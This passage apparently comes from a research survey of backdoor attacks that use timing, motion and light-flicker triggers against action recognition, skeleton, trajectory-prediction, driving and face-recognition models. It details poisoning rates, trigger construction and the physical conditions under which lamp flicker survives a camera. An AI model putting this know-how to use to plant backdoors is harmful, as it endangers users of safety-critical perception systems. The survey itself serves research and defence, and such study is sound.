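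A one-frame delay was less reliable when each frame covered less time. With 20 frames per recording instead of ten, its success rate on CIFAR10-DVS fell to 76%. The researchers also tried to restrict the backdoor to recordings from three chosen classes. About 80% of those recordings were classified as the target class when triggered, but so were 27% to 41% of triggered recordings from the other classes.

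These datasets probably make timing triggers easier to learn than ordinary video would. For N-MNIST and N-Caltech101, a motorized camera made the same three small movements in front of every picture, and for CIFAR10-DVS, each picture moved around a screen along a fixed path. Every clean recording in a dataset therefore has nearly the same sequence of motion, so a swap stands out. In ordinary video, people start, stop and turn at different times, so the network has no fixed sequence to compare a recording with.

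### Moving events in time with correct labels

*Temporal Poisoning*, from July 2026, presents a clean-label attack that moves single events instead of whole frames. A function φ replaces each event's time and leaves the rest alone:

(x, y, t, p) → (x, y, φ(t), p).

The researchers tried three such functions on recordings of length Δ. Concentrating squeezes all events into a short window of width w starting at t0, with φ(t) = t0 + (w/Δ)·t. Front-loading moves events towards the start, with φ(t) = Δ·(t/Δ)^γ and γ greater than 1. Shifting adds a constant δ to every time and wraps events that pass the end back to the beginning, with φ(t) = (t + δ) mod Δ.

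Suppose an 8-millisecond recording contains five events and is divided into four 2-millisecond bins. The window for concentrating runs from 4 to 6 milliseconds, γ is 2 and δ is 4.

| Event | Original time | Concentrated | Front-loaded | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A, brighter | 1 | 4.25 | 0.125 | 5 |
| Pixel B, brighter | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Pixel A, darker | 3 | 4.75 | 1.125 | 7 |
| Pixel A, brighter | 5 | 5.25 | 3.125 | 1 |
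| Pixel C, darker | 7 | 5.75 | 6.125 | 3 |
| Events per bin | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 5, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |

Summing the events over time gives the same image in every column, with two brighter events and one darker event at A, one brighter event at B and one darker event at C. This holds for any φ because the trigger doesn't change any event's pixel or polarity. A check that first sums the recording over time therefore gets the same input with or without the trigger.

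Each recording had 16 bins. Concentrating put all events into one bin, front-loading moved them into the first four, and shifting moved every bin by eight places. The datasets were N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and DVS-Gesture, which shows people making hand and arm gestures. The class poisoning rate was 10% for N-MNIST (592 recordings) and CIFAR10-DVS (90 recordings), and 50% for DVS-Gesture (48 recordings). The researchers attacked a convolutional spiking network and a small spiking transformer, each time taking a clean model and training it further on the poisoned data. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs.

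| Dataset, network | Concentrated | Front-loaded | Shifted | Clean accuracy, no poisoning | Clean accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, convolutional | 100 | 69 | 22 | 99 | 99 |
| N-MNIST, transformer | 100 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 97–98 |
| DVS-Gesture, convolutional | 84 | 73 | 2 | 78 | 77 |
| DVS-Gesture, transformer | 100 | 53 | 3 | 93 | 67–70 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, convolutional | 78 | 100 | 5 | 62 | 54–55 |
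| CIFAR10-DVS, transformer | 63 | 100 | 4 | 60 | 46–49 |

In five of the six cases, at least one trigger succeeded every time. The CIFAR10-DVS results for concentrating varied widely between runs, with standard errors of 22 and 31 percentage points.

The large losses of clean accuracy are more likely to come from something common to all three attacks, such as the second phase of training, than from the backdoor itself. The DVS-Gesture transformer lost about 25 points even with the shift, which installed hardly any backdoor. Running the second phase on clean data would show how much of the loss it causes by itself.

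A clean model can also be sensitive to timing. *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) describes an attack that needs no poisoning and instead searches each recording for spikes to move. On DVS-Gesture, it succeeded more than 90% of the time while moving fewer than 2% of the spikes. The fixed functions that *Temporal Poisoning* uses to re-time recordings do not have this effect on N-MNIST, where a clean convolutional network assigned at most 1.18% of the re-timed recordings to the target class. The same test would be useful on DVS-Gesture, where the attack without poisoning succeeded.

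The number of poisoned recordings needed differs between datasets. On N-MNIST, concentrating reached a 100% success rate with 59 recordings, less than 0.1% of the training set. On CIFAR10-DVS, nine recordings gave 84% and 45 gave 100%. On DVS-Gesture, nine gave 16%, and the success rate never exceeded 84%. The position of the crowded bin also matters. On DVS-Gesture, the success rate was about 80% with that bin at either end of the recording and 18% with it near the middle.

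### Why the shift failed

Like the other two functions, the shift changes the time of every event, but it keeps the intervals between events, except where events wrap round. If all three functions had worked, the network might have been reacting to any change in the time stamps. The researchers take the shift's failure as evidence that the backdoor depends on how closely events crowd together. This fits the behaviour of spiking neurons, which respond differently when their inputs coincide. The neurons in the convolutional network for N-MNIST do not leak, but crowding still affects them because a neuron can spike only once per bin and loses any excess input when it resets.

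Grouping the events into frames suggests a simpler explanation. A concentrated recording has one very crowded frame and fifteen empty ones, and a network could learn to recognize either kind without comparing frames. Even the frame-averaging model that cannot detect reordering could do this. Front-loading also changes the frames themselves. Of the three triggers, only the shift keeps every frame intact and changes just their order, and it failed.

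The results from *T-Backdoor* show that spiking networks can learn order despite this failure. On CIFAR10-DVS, with 1% of the training set poisoned, a single swap succeeded 52.2% of the time and a one-frame delay 75.7%. In *Temporal Poisoning*, the 90 shifted recordings also made up 1% of that dataset, but the success rate was 5% or less. The networks, triggers and labels all differed between the two papers, and the labels may explain much of the gap.

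If a network can still recognize a shifted recording with a correct label, it is unlikely to learn the shift. A recording squeezed into one bin is probably much harder to recognize, so the network must learn something else that predicts the label. Concentrating would then serve as both the trigger and the disturbance, which Zhao and colleagues had to add to their video clips separately. Measuring how often a clean network still recognizes concentrated and shifted recordings of the target class would help check this explanation. Shifted recordings with false labels would provide a second check.

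### Reversed, shuffled and dropped frames in ordinary video

Very little work exists on such triggers for ordinary colour video. No published experiment appears to have used reversed playback, shuffled frames or dropped frames as a backdoor trigger, and the closest case is frame lag. Recent work, such as *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, still starts from image patterns.

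We can therefore only infer which models could learn these triggers. A model that averages frames cannot learn reversal or shuffling, and dropping a few frames would barely change its average. Models that compare neighbouring frames, such as I3D, SlowFast and TSM, should learn shuffling easily, because it fills the clip with sudden jumps. A dropped frame causes only one small jump, which looks much like a quick movement. Lag worked on all three networks, with success rates on UCF-101 of 99.97% for SlowFast and 97.96% for TSM.

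*Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025) offers some support from a different task, judging whether people in generated videos move realistically. Its network trained on real videos with shuffled, reversed or copied frames, much as a backdoored model trains on poisoned ones. On new videos, its score for unnatural action rose as each distortion became more severe. A second score, based on the difference between neighbouring frames, missed the copied frames because copies are identical. A defender who looks only for abrupt changes between frames would also miss a trigger that freezes the video.

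Reversal is likely to be harder to learn than shuffling. It keeps neighbouring frames together, so there are no sudden jumps, and the model has to learn which way an action normally runs. Pouring water looks wrong in reverse, but waving looks almost the same. A change of speed raises a similar problem, since a walk at 1.2 times its normal speed could be a brisk walk. A plain delay would hardly work in a long recording, because a clip that starts a few frames earlier is still an ordinary clip. Training often uses clips with random starting points, which teaches a model to ignore such differences.

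All these triggers also need movement in the scene, unlike a coloured square, which works equally well in a still one. If a camera watches an empty room, swapping two frames or reversing the clip changes almost nothing, so the backdoor will probably stay inactive.

### Faults that could set off the backdoor by accident

Cameras and networks often produce timing faults without any attacker. A weak connection can freeze a video for a few frames and then skip ahead, as frame lag does. Converting film from 24 to 30 frames per second may repeat every fourth frame. A busy recorder may drop frames, and a software error may deliver two frames in the wrong order.

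*Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection* (2025) describes changing playback speed as a typical way to hide copied video and tests speeds of 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5. *T-Backdoor* also uses 0.5 and 1.2 as trigger settings, so a backdoor that responds to speed in general could react to a re-uploaded video whose speed was changed only to hide the copying.

With an event camera, a quick gesture in an otherwise still scene would put most of the events into one or two bins, as the trigger that concentrates events does. Swapping two particular frames that are far apart is the least likely of these triggers to occur by chance.

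Such accidents can help or harm the attacker. A person who notices a freeze has no reason to suspect an attack. But if the shop's model outputs "walking" every time the connection stutters, the owner may start to investigate. Clean training clips that already contain the fault would also weaken its link to the target class, because they keep their correct labels. The experiments with lag and re-timing measured attack success on clips with the trigger and accuracy on clean test sets, but not how often the backdoor would respond to real stutters, frame-rate conversions or changes of speed.

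## Movements of people and objects as triggers

An attacker can activate a motion trigger just by moving in a certain way in front of the camera, whereas a timing trigger requires someone to edit the video or interfere with the camera's connection. *Physical Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (Zheng et al., 2024) used nodding, bending sideways and crossing the hands in front of the body as triggers.

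The attacked models perform skeleton action recognition, which uses joint positions over time instead of images. A depth camera or a pose-estimation program locates a person's joints, and the model receives only their positions. Microsoft's Kinect V2 depth camera tracks 25 joints, which reduces each frame to 75 numbers. Two of the networks, CTR-GCN and INFO-GCN, treat the skeleton as a graph and pass information between joints. The third, Hyperformer, is a transformer. The datasets were NTU RGB+D, with 56,880 sequences in 60 classes; an extension of it with 120 classes; and PKU-MMD, with almost 20,000 action instances in 51 classes.

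### Adding a movement to a recorded skeleton

An attacker who supplies skeleton data can change the joint coordinates directly, but careless changes distort the body. Suppose a forearm 25 cm long hangs straight down and the attacker wants to raise it to the horizontal. If the wrist moves in a straight line, it is 17.7 cm from the elbow halfway through, so the forearm shrinks by almost a third and then grows back.

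Zheng and colleagues avoid this by rotating the bones. They choose where a key joint, such as the hand, should start and end, and use inverse kinematics to find the joint angles that put it there. They then recompute the positions outwards from a fixed root joint, such as the shoulder:

p′j − p′i = Rj·(pj − pi).

Here i is the joint just before j on the path from the root, p and p′ are the old and new positions, and Rj is the combined rotation of all the joints from the root to j. A rotation does not change a bone's length. Joints beyond the key joint turn with it, as the fingers do with the hand.

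The movement's duration and its extent, such as the angle of the bend, vary randomly within a set range from one poisoned sequence to the next. People differ in how far and how fast they bend, so a network that had learned only one exact movement might not respond when someone else performed it.

The triggers differ in how many joints they move. Nodding moves only the head joint, crossing the hands moves ten, and bending sideways moves sixteen, because the whole upper body turns around the base of the spine.

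### Success with false and with correct labels

In the false-label attack, the attacker added the movement to randomly chosen sequences and relabelled them as the target class, which was "drink water" in NTU RGB+D. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates, in per cent, among the three networks on that dataset.

| Poisoning rate | Nodding | Bending sideways | Crossing the hands |
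|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7–20.3 | 7.0–19.2 | 22.6–29.7 |
| 0.2% | 24.0–27.4 | 45.7–54.3 | 39.5–57.6 |
| 0.5% | 50.6–69.5 | 82.0–88.0 | 76.5–84.2 |
| 1% | 80.3–85.5 | 85.7–92.5 | 86.1–93.7 |
| 2% | 92.8–97.6 | 89.9–99.2 | 90.3–98.7 |
| 5% | 95.1–99.3 | 93.6–99.6 | 94.4–99.8 |

The larger movements need less poisoned data to work as triggers, but nodding is about as effective once 2% of the data is poisoned. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.35 percentage points on any dataset.

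When the labels were kept correct, the attacker altered 30% to 90% of the target class and added slight noise to weaken its original features. Success rates stayed below 80% on every network and dataset. Nodding did worst on the 120-class dataset, where altering 90% of the class gave success rates between 33.55% and 39.98%.

Unlike the studies of image patterns in action recognition, these experiments allow a comparison between attacks with correct labels and attacks with false labels that alter the same number of training sequences. If the 60 classes of NTU RGB+D are equally large, 30% of one class is 0.5% of the whole training set, which equals a poisoning rate of 0.5% with false labels.

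| Trigger | False labels, 0.5% of all data | Correct labels, 30% of the class | Correct labels, 90% of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodding | 50.6–69.5 | 43.3–54.3 | 53.6–69.3 |
| Bending sideways | 82.0–88.0 | 60.2–64.8 | 73.0–77.1 |
| Crossing the hands | 76.5–84.2 | 62.5–64.3 | 74.5–79.1 |

For the same amount of altered data, the success rate was 3 to 26 percentage points lower with correct labels than with false ones, depending on the trigger and the network. Even with three times as much altered data, the bending trigger was less successful with correct labels than with false ones. Labeling therefore affects the success rate, at least for skeletons, and the gap would presumably be wider without the added noise.

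The results for bending on PKU-MMD are a poor guide to how well the bend would work with an unrelated target class. With false labels on only 0.1% of the data, bending had a success rate of at least 95.74%, while nodding never exceeded 3.67%. But the target class was "bow", which resembles a sideways bend, so the networks had little to learn. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned network mistakes a sideways bend for a bow. It probably does so less than about 70% of the time, since that is roughly the success rate when 30% of the real bows contained the trigger. Poisoning therefore probably accounts for some of the 95%.

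### Live performers in front of a sensor

Zheng and colleagues also recorded people performing the triggers in front of a Kinect V2 and tested the recordings on networks trained on edited skeletons with false labels. These are the success rates for NTU RGB+D, in per cent.

| Trigger | Edited, 1% poisoned | Live, 1% poisoned | Edited, 2% poisoned | Live, 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodding | 80.28–85.50 | 35.57–41.87 | 92.75–97.58 | 66.83–71.40 |
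| Crossing the hands | 86.10–93.68 | 66.91–71.82 | 90.28–98.67 | 81.93–90.64 |
| Bending sideways | 85.67–92.49 | 69.83–81.62 | 89.91–99.20 | 88.73–91.72 |

At a 2% poisoning rate, bending works almost as well live as it does in edited video, while nodding does 22 to 31 percentage points worse live. An attacker who tested only on edited data would therefore have thought the two triggers were about equally good. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 2% improved live nodding by about 30 points, so poisoning more data might have improved it further, but the live test stopped at 2%.

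Zheng and colleagues write that most models recognize the triggers more than 85% of the time at this rate. Across the three datasets, 14 of the 27 combinations of trigger and network pass that mark, and none of those 14 involve nodding. The main paper does not report results by performer, so it is unclear whether the failures came from everyone or mostly from a few people who moved differently.

A nod is a much weaker trigger because it moves the skeleton far less, as a rough calculation shows. In a sample skeleton from PhysioNet's *KINECAL 1.0.3*, a collection of Kinect recordings, the head joint is 14 cm from the neck joint and 66 cm from the base of the spine. A 30-degree nod moves the head joint about 7 cm and moves no other joint. A 30-degree sideways bend moves the head about 34 cm and also moves fifteen other joints. Errors in the sensor's estimate of a single joint can therefore obscure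 the nod much more easily than the bend. A large movement also disturbs the original action, which leaves the network less evidence for the correct class.

Crossing the hands lost somewhat more effectiveness as a trigger than bending did in the live test, perhaps because one hand can hide the other from the sensor. The KINECAL sample marks its left-hand joint as "inferred", meaning the sensor estimated the joint's position instead of tracking it.

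The sensor may have made the live test easier. PKU-MMD was also recorded with a Kinect V2, according to *3D Skeleton Datasets for Online Action Detection*, a catalogue from the French research institute IRISA, so for at least that dataset the test used new recordings but the same type of sensor.

As with any motion trigger, the networks may have learned only a posture, such as a person bent to one side, rather than the movement. A good control would show people who stay bent throughout the sequence. Playing the sequence backwards would not settle the question, because a steady bend and return looks much the same in both directions.

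### Ordinary movements that set off the backdoor

People nod in conversation, bend sideways to look past someone and cross their hands while they wait, so they could activate triggers based on these movements by accident. If a shop's backdoored model responded to nods with a 70% success rate, and 100 customers a day nodded while carrying a box, the model would mislabel 70 of them as "walking", probably enough to make the owner suspicious.

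Zheng and colleagues report no test of this kind, but their clean accuracy results provide partial evidence. NTU RGB+D has separate classes for nodding and for crossing the hands in front. If the backdoored networks had classified every ordinary nod as "drink water", accuracy would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, because nods make up a sixtieth of the data. With nodding as the trigger and 5% of the data poisoned, accuracy fell by at most 0.14 points, so the networks evidently distinguished most ordinary nods from the trigger.

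However, the people in that class only nod, whereas the attacker added nods to other actions, such as throwing or sitting down. The networks may have learned to respond to a nod combined with another action, and a customer who nods while carrying a box also combines the two. Testing for accidental activation would require long recordings of everyday behaviour in which nobody is trying to trigger the backdoor.

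Randomly varying the trigger's duration and extent probably makes accidental activation more likely. The variation trains the network to accept a range of movements so that different people can perform the trigger, but a wider range also includes more ordinary movements. A narrower range would make accidental activation less likely but the trigger harder to perform.

*BadHMP* (Xu, Wang and Chang, 2024) uses a very narrow trigger, a single left-arm movement, to attack human motion prediction. In this task, a model receives 50 frames of joint positions and predicts the next 25. A robot could use such predictions to keep out of a person's way. Xu and colleagues copied the arm movement from one recording onto other people's skeletons, scaling it so that each arm kept its own bone lengths. They then replaced the future movement of the whole body with one of their choosing.

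On the Human3.6M dataset, a clean network's prediction one second ahead was on average 168.5 mm per joint from the attacker's chosen movement, compared with 7.1 mm for the backdoored network. The backdoor raised the error on ordinary recordings only from 118.3 to 121.1 mm. But the trigger always used the same recorded arm movement, and all the tests used motion-capture data. A live performer could not reproduce that movement exactly, and the tests did not establish how close an imitation would have to be.

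### Manoeuvres by other vehicles

Accidental activation has received more attention in research on driving. A self-driving car uses the recent paths of nearby vehicles to predict where they will go. In Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues' *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), the attacker drives one of those vehicles and performs a set manoeuvre that makes the model predict that another vehicle is about to brake or turn. The self-driving car may then react to a movement that will not happen.

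One of their triggers was braking to a stop within two seconds. A vehicle with initial speed v0 travels the distance

v0·(t − t²/4)

in t seconds. At 10 metres per second, it covers 7.5 metres in the first second and 2.5 in the next. Messaoud and colleagues inserted vehicles with this or another trigger into traffic from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and changed the future path of the target vehicle to one in which it brakes.

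The error is the average distance between the predicted and labelled paths. On data with the trigger, the label is the attacker's chosen path, so a small error means the backdoor works. A clean model's error on ordinary data was 3.5 metres. The errors below, also in metres, are with 30% of the training data altered.

| Trigger | Error with the trigger | Error on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle 25 metres ahead or behind | about 3.4 | 3.9 |
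| A vehicle braking at a random position | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| A vehicle slowing, speeding up and slowing again | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Vehicles often happen to be 25 metres ahead or behind, so ordinary traffic can activate the position trigger. The trigger is also harder to learn because the training data contain many vehicles in that position whose neighbours do not brake. These contradictory examples raise the model's error on ordinary data too. Messaoud and colleagues chose the slowing and speeding pattern because it was rare in the dataset, and the model learned it better than plain braking. A rare movement therefore helps the attacker because the model learns it more easily and other drivers seldom produce it by chance.

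Combining two common features can also make a rare trigger. When the trigger was the attacker's car braking at a particular position, altering 5% of the training data reduced the error with the trigger to about the level for ordinary data. The attack worked even when the braking car was behind the target vehicle, where it should not influence what the target does next. A vehicle copying another's movements was also an effective trigger, but the attacker would need to control both cars and coordinate their movements. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) instead optimizes the trigger and disguises it as realistic driving.

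Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, observed accidental activation directly. They attacked simulated driving agents trained on recorded states, actions and rewards. In one attack, the trigger was two cars overtaking the agent's car at the same time, one on each side or otherwise coordinated. The agent also performed the attacker's chosen action when only one car overtook, which would soon expose the backdoor on a real road.

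Their remedy, negative training, requires a precise definition of the trigger. A rule in temporal logic specifies which region each attacking car must enter and when. If the trigger is two cars overtaking together, both cars must meet their conditions. A program gives each simulated path a score that is positive if the path satisfies the rule, and changes the cars' starting positions and speeds until it finds paths that do. The training data also includes paths that clearly fail the rule but still resemble the trigger, paired with the agent's correct action. The agent therefore trains on examples in which a single overtaking car does not change the correct action. Clean nods in NTU RGB+D may have had a similar effect, although nobody included them for that purpose.

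*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes BackdooRL, an earlier backdoor attack on agents that play competitive games. A particular sequence of moves by the opponent makes the backdoored agent start losing.

### From joint positions to pixels

All the models attacked so far take positions or similar measurements as input, and the trigger is a change in those numbers. A model that takes ordinary video as input has to detect the movement from the pixels. A Kinect skeleton contains 75 numbers per frame, while a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528, most of which describe clothing, walls and furniture.

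When a person faces the camera, a 30-degree nod moves the head joint about 7 cm forwards but only 2 cm down. A depth camera measures the forward movement, but an ordinary camera records it mainly as a change in the head's appearance. If the person is 1.7 metres tall and fills half the height of the frame, the 2 cm drop is little more than one pixel, whereas a 30-degree sideways bend moves the head by about 22 pixels. The bend should therefore survive the change from depth cameras to ordinary video much better than the nod.

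Poisoned data is also harder to prepare for video than for skeletons. An attacker can add a bending movement to a skeleton with a few rotations, but adding one to a video requires filming someone or generating convincing new frames. No published experiment appears to have used a performed movement as a backdoor trigger for action recognition in ordinary colour video.

Some systems run a pose-estimation program on the video and pass the skeleton, rather than the pixels, to the action model. Errors in the estimated poses could stop a movement from working as a trigger, and the Kinect test does not measure this. Attackers can also target the pose estimator itself. In *Invisibility Cloak*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in pose estimators so that a trigger in the picture stops them from detecting any person.

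*BadAction* (2026), the closest recent work on video, attacks models that generate video in response to a user's movement commands. The trigger is a short sequence of these commands rather than movement in the scene, and after it the generated picture freezes.

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, so it would be a natural target for a motion trigger. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) attacks models that use gait data from wearable sensors, but its trigger is a small computed signal that is added to the readings and differs for each recording, rather than a way of walking. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (2022) found little research on deceiving gait systems in front of the sensor, even without backdoors.

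However, people can learn to walk in a prescribed way. *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (2020) describes imitators who use a treadmill to match another person's gait closely enough to threaten authentication by wearable sensors. A backdoor attacker's task would be easier, because they could choose a walk they already found comfortable and poison the model to respond to it. The walk would still have to be unusual enough that other people did not walk that way by chance.

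## Producing flicker with real light and recording it with a camera

The flicker attacks on face authentication used edited files, in which a program set the brightness of every frame exactly. In a real room, the flicker has to come from a lamp or a screen, and the camera changes it before the model receives it.

### A light bulb that fools clean models

The main physical evidence comes from an attack without a backdoor. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) searched for a flicker pattern that made a clean action-recognition network give a wrong answer, then fooled such networks by playing the pattern through a light bulb. This shows that a lamp and a camera can carry a flicker signal to a model. They did not test whether a model can learn a backdoor that responds to such a signal.

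The pattern adds the same offset to every pixel of a frame:

x̂i = xi + δi,

where δi consists of three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The I3D network took 90 frames, so the whole pattern has only 270 numbers, however large the picture is. Pony and colleagues chose them to minimize

loss + λ·(β1·D1 + β2·D2),

where the loss is low when the network prefers any wrong class, and the weights λ, β1 and β2 set the importance of two penalties. D1 is the average of δi², so it keeps the offsets small. D2 penalizes roughness. It averages (δi+1 − δi)², which is large when neighbouring frames differ, and (δi+1 − 2δi + δi−1)², which is large when the pattern spikes. In one juggling video, they found a smooth pattern with an average offset of 7.45% of the brightness range less noticeable than a rough one with an average offset of 2.97%.

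A pattern made for a single video fooled I3D every time with an average offset of 1%. A pattern meant to work on any video has to be much stronger. Pony and colleagues computed one from about 20,000 Kinetics clips, with an average offset of 15.5%, or about 40 of 255 brightness levels. It fooled I3D on 93.0% of 5,000 test clips.

This universal pattern has to start exactly when the clip does, which an attacker with a lamp cannot arrange. The researchers therefore computed another version, shifting the pattern by a random number of frames at each step of the search and wrapping its end round to the beginning. This version needs no synchronization and fooled I3D on 83.1% of clips, with an average offset of 18.0%.

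Strong flicker also causes errors when its pattern is random. When the offsets switched at random between the lowest and highest values of a universal pattern limited to 20% of the brightness range, I3D misclassified 48.0% of the clips it had previously classified correctly. With a limit of 5%, random flicker caused errors on 12.2% of clips and the optimized pattern on 26.2%. Any physical test of a flicker backdoor should therefore include a clean model under the same light. Its errors would probably be spread over many classes rather than concentrated in the one class that a backdoor has to produce.

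The physical demonstration used a colour LED bulb controlled over Wi-Fi and a camera recording 25 frames per second. The bulb was set to about half its maximum brightness so that the pattern could both raise and lower the brightness. The pattern was smoothed because the bulb takes time to change, and its colours were corrected for differences between the bulb and the camera.

One demonstration used a flicker pattern computed from a recording of a person ironing and played it in a similar scene where the person's position and clothes were different. I3D's prediction changed from "ironing" to "drawing" and changed back after the flicker stopped. The change was delayed because I3D always classified the latest 90 frames (3.6 seconds), and the flicker had to fill enough of them. In a second demonstration, the universal pattern worked without a prior recording of the scene, but people could see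 the light flickering.

Pony and colleagues published example videos and a plot of the ironing test, but they did not report distances or a success rate over repeated trials. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how reliable it is. A backdoor attacker would have an advantage, because they could choose a rhythm that cameras record well and then train the model to respond to it.

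### When the lamp and the camera are out of step

The blue-channel trigger alternates between a normal and a darker frame, so one cycle lasts two frames. For a camera that records 30 frames per second, the lamp must flicker at 15 cycles per second (15 Hz). This is the fastest flicker the camera can record, and recording it depends heavily on timing.

Suppose the lamp's brightness varies around its average as cos(2π·15t + φ), where t is the time in seconds and the phase φ describes how far the lamp is out of step with the camera. The camera takes frame j at time j/30, so it records

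cos(πj + φ) = (−1)^j·cos φ.

The factor (−1)^j makes the frames alternate between bright and dark, and cos φ sets the strength of the alternation. When the lamp and camera are in step, φ is 0 and the flicker is recorded at full strength. At 60 degrees, it is recorded at half strength. At 90 degrees, a quarter of a cycle, the camera takes every frame as the lamp passes through its average brightness, so the flicker disappears from the recording, although a person in the room can still see the lamp flashing.

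If the attacker switches the lamp on at a random moment, the recorded flicker has less than half its full strength a third of the time. In half of all cases, cos φ is negative and the bright and dark frames swap. This could also cause a problem for Guo and colleagues' network, because their flicker always began with a normal frame. Poisoned clips with random starting points, like the shifts that Pony and colleagues used, could teach a network to accept both orders, but they would not help when the camera records no flicker.

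In practice, a lamp and a camera never run at exactly matching rates. If a camera records a 15.1 Hz lamp at 30 frames per second, the recorded flicker fades out every five seconds and then returns. This might help an attacker who can try several times. A larger mismatch is worse because the flicker fades more often. The videos in Replay-Attack run at 25 frames per second, so a pattern that repeats every two frames has a frequency of 12.5 Hz. If a camera records a 12.5 Hz lamp at 30 frames per second, the flicker fades out every six frames. The attacker therefore has to match the lamp to the camera at the door, regardless of the training videos' frame rate.

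Clip sampling can also remove a flicker that repeats every two frames. Bhalerao and colleagues' detector kept every second frame of video at 24 frames per second, which would have removed such a flicker before the network processed the clip. The frequency trigger survived a similar reduction in frames because it does not depend on alternation between frames.

### Exposure time and slower rhythms

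A camera collects light for some time to make each frame, so it records the lamp's average brightness over that exposure. For a lamp with frequency f and an exposure of e seconds, the averaging multiplies the strength of the flicker by

sin(πfe) / (πfe).

A 15 Hz flicker keeps 64% of its strength at an exposure of 1/30 second and 90% at 1/60 second. Suppose a lamp makes the average blue value swing between 48 and 120, a difference of 72 levels, when the exposure is extremely short. At 1/30 second, the difference falls to about 46 levels, or to 23 if the lamp is also 60 degrees out of step.

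Slower flicker avoids most of these losses. The table applies the same formulas to a camera that records 30 frames per second.

| Frames per cycle | Lamp frequency | Strength left at 1/30 s | Strength left at 1/60 s | Can a bad phase remove it? | If every second frame is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 Hz | 64% | 90% | Yes | No flicker |
| 4 | 7.5 Hz | 90% | 97% | No | Two frames per cycle |
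| 8 | 3.75 Hz | 97% | 99% | No | Four frames per cycle |
| 30 | 1 Hz | Over 99% | Over 99% | No | Fifteen frames per cycle |

With four frames per cycle, the recorded values are cos φ, −sin φ, −cos φ and sin φ. When the first and third are close to zero, the second and fourth are near full strength, so the flicker never disappears.

The two-frame rhythm that Guo and colleagues chose for its low visibility is therefore the hardest to reproduce with a lamp. The 2019 brightness trigger reached 100% success in edited files at 4 to 6 Hz. This range looks more promising for a physical attack, because a lamp's 5 Hz flicker would keep 95% of its strength even with a 1/30-second exposure, but it would probably be easier to notice.

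Unlike a lamp whose brightness changes smoothly, a screen holds each frame until the next one appears. Suppose the screen and the camera both run at 30 frames per second. With an exposure of 1/60 of a second, half of the possible timings keep each exposure within a single displayed frame, and the flicker keeps its full strength. With the other timings, each exposure mixes a bright frame and a dark one, and an equal mixture removes the flicker. With an exposure of 1/30 of a second, any error in timing causes some mixing.

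### Rolling shutters and stripes

Phone cameras and webcams commonly have a rolling shutter, which exposes the lines of a picture one after another. In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), Li, Wang and colleagues, who did not design the frequency trigger, assumed a delay of 1/75,000 of a second between lines, as in a Samsung Galaxy S10. At that rate, a picture with 1,080 lines takes 14.4 milliseconds to scan, during which a 15 Hz lamp goes through 78 degrees of its cycle.

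If the lamp is 90 degrees out of step at the first line, it is 168 degrees out of step at the last, so the flicker is absent at the first line and at 98% of its strength at the last. A rolling shutter can therefore record some flicker when a camera that exposed all its lines together would record none. But the recorded flicker is uneven across the picture, unlike the uniform change in the edited training videos, and it leaves a faint gradient in each frame that per-frame inspection might detect.

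A lamp that flickers faster produces stripes. At 345 Hz, one of the settings that Li and colleagues used, the lamp completes a cycle every 217 lines, so the picture contains about five pairs of light and dark stripes. The same researchers report that people stop perceiving flicker above about 70 Hz, so this lamp would look steady to a person. *Light Can Hack Your Face!* uses the stripes as its trigger and colours them by flickering red, green and blue LEDs at different rates. Every frame contains the stripes, so they are an image pattern rather than a temporal trigger.

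The attacker secretly installs such a lamp in the room where the victim registers for face recognition, so the stored photo of the victim has stripes. The attacker later stands under a similar lamp, and the system compares two striped images. In simulations where the face-recognition model trained on 20 striped photos of the victim, attacks with coloured stripes succeeded 86% to 89% of the time, with up to three attempts per attacker.

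The physical test used two phones, a 20-watt LED and five people, who formed ten pairs of attacker and victim. With the lamp half a metre from the phone in an office setting, attacks succeeded for one to four of the ten pairs (10% to 40%). With one phone and one face-verification model, 20% of attacks succeeded at one metre and none at one and a half metres. The striped photo was only stored for comparison and nobody retrained a model, so the result does not show that a network learned a backdoor from real light.

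The same effect can fool clean models. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) describes an LED that switches at close to 2,000 Hz and creates stripes that can stop a system from detecting a face.

### Other light and automatic camera settings

Light from windows and other lamps weakens the flicker because it adds a steady amount to every frame. If the attacker's lamp supplies a quarter of the light on a face and varies by 30% around its average, the total light varies by only 7.5%.

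Distance has the same effect. Suppose a small lamp half a metre away gives as much light as the rest of the room, or 50% of the total. Its light falls with the square of the distance, so it supplies 20% at one metre and 10% at one and a half. This would fit the failure of Li and colleagues' attack at one and a half metres, and they observed that the stripes grew fainter. In their simulations, the attack also generally succeeded less often as the room light increased.

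Automatic exposure can help or harm the attacker. A bright lamp makes the camera shorten its exposure, which preserves more of the flicker, so Li and colleagues recommend a strong LED. But a camera that keeps adjusting to hold the average brightness steady could cancel slow flicker, such as a cycle lasting several seconds. It is unlikely to react fast enough to cancel 5 Hz flicker.

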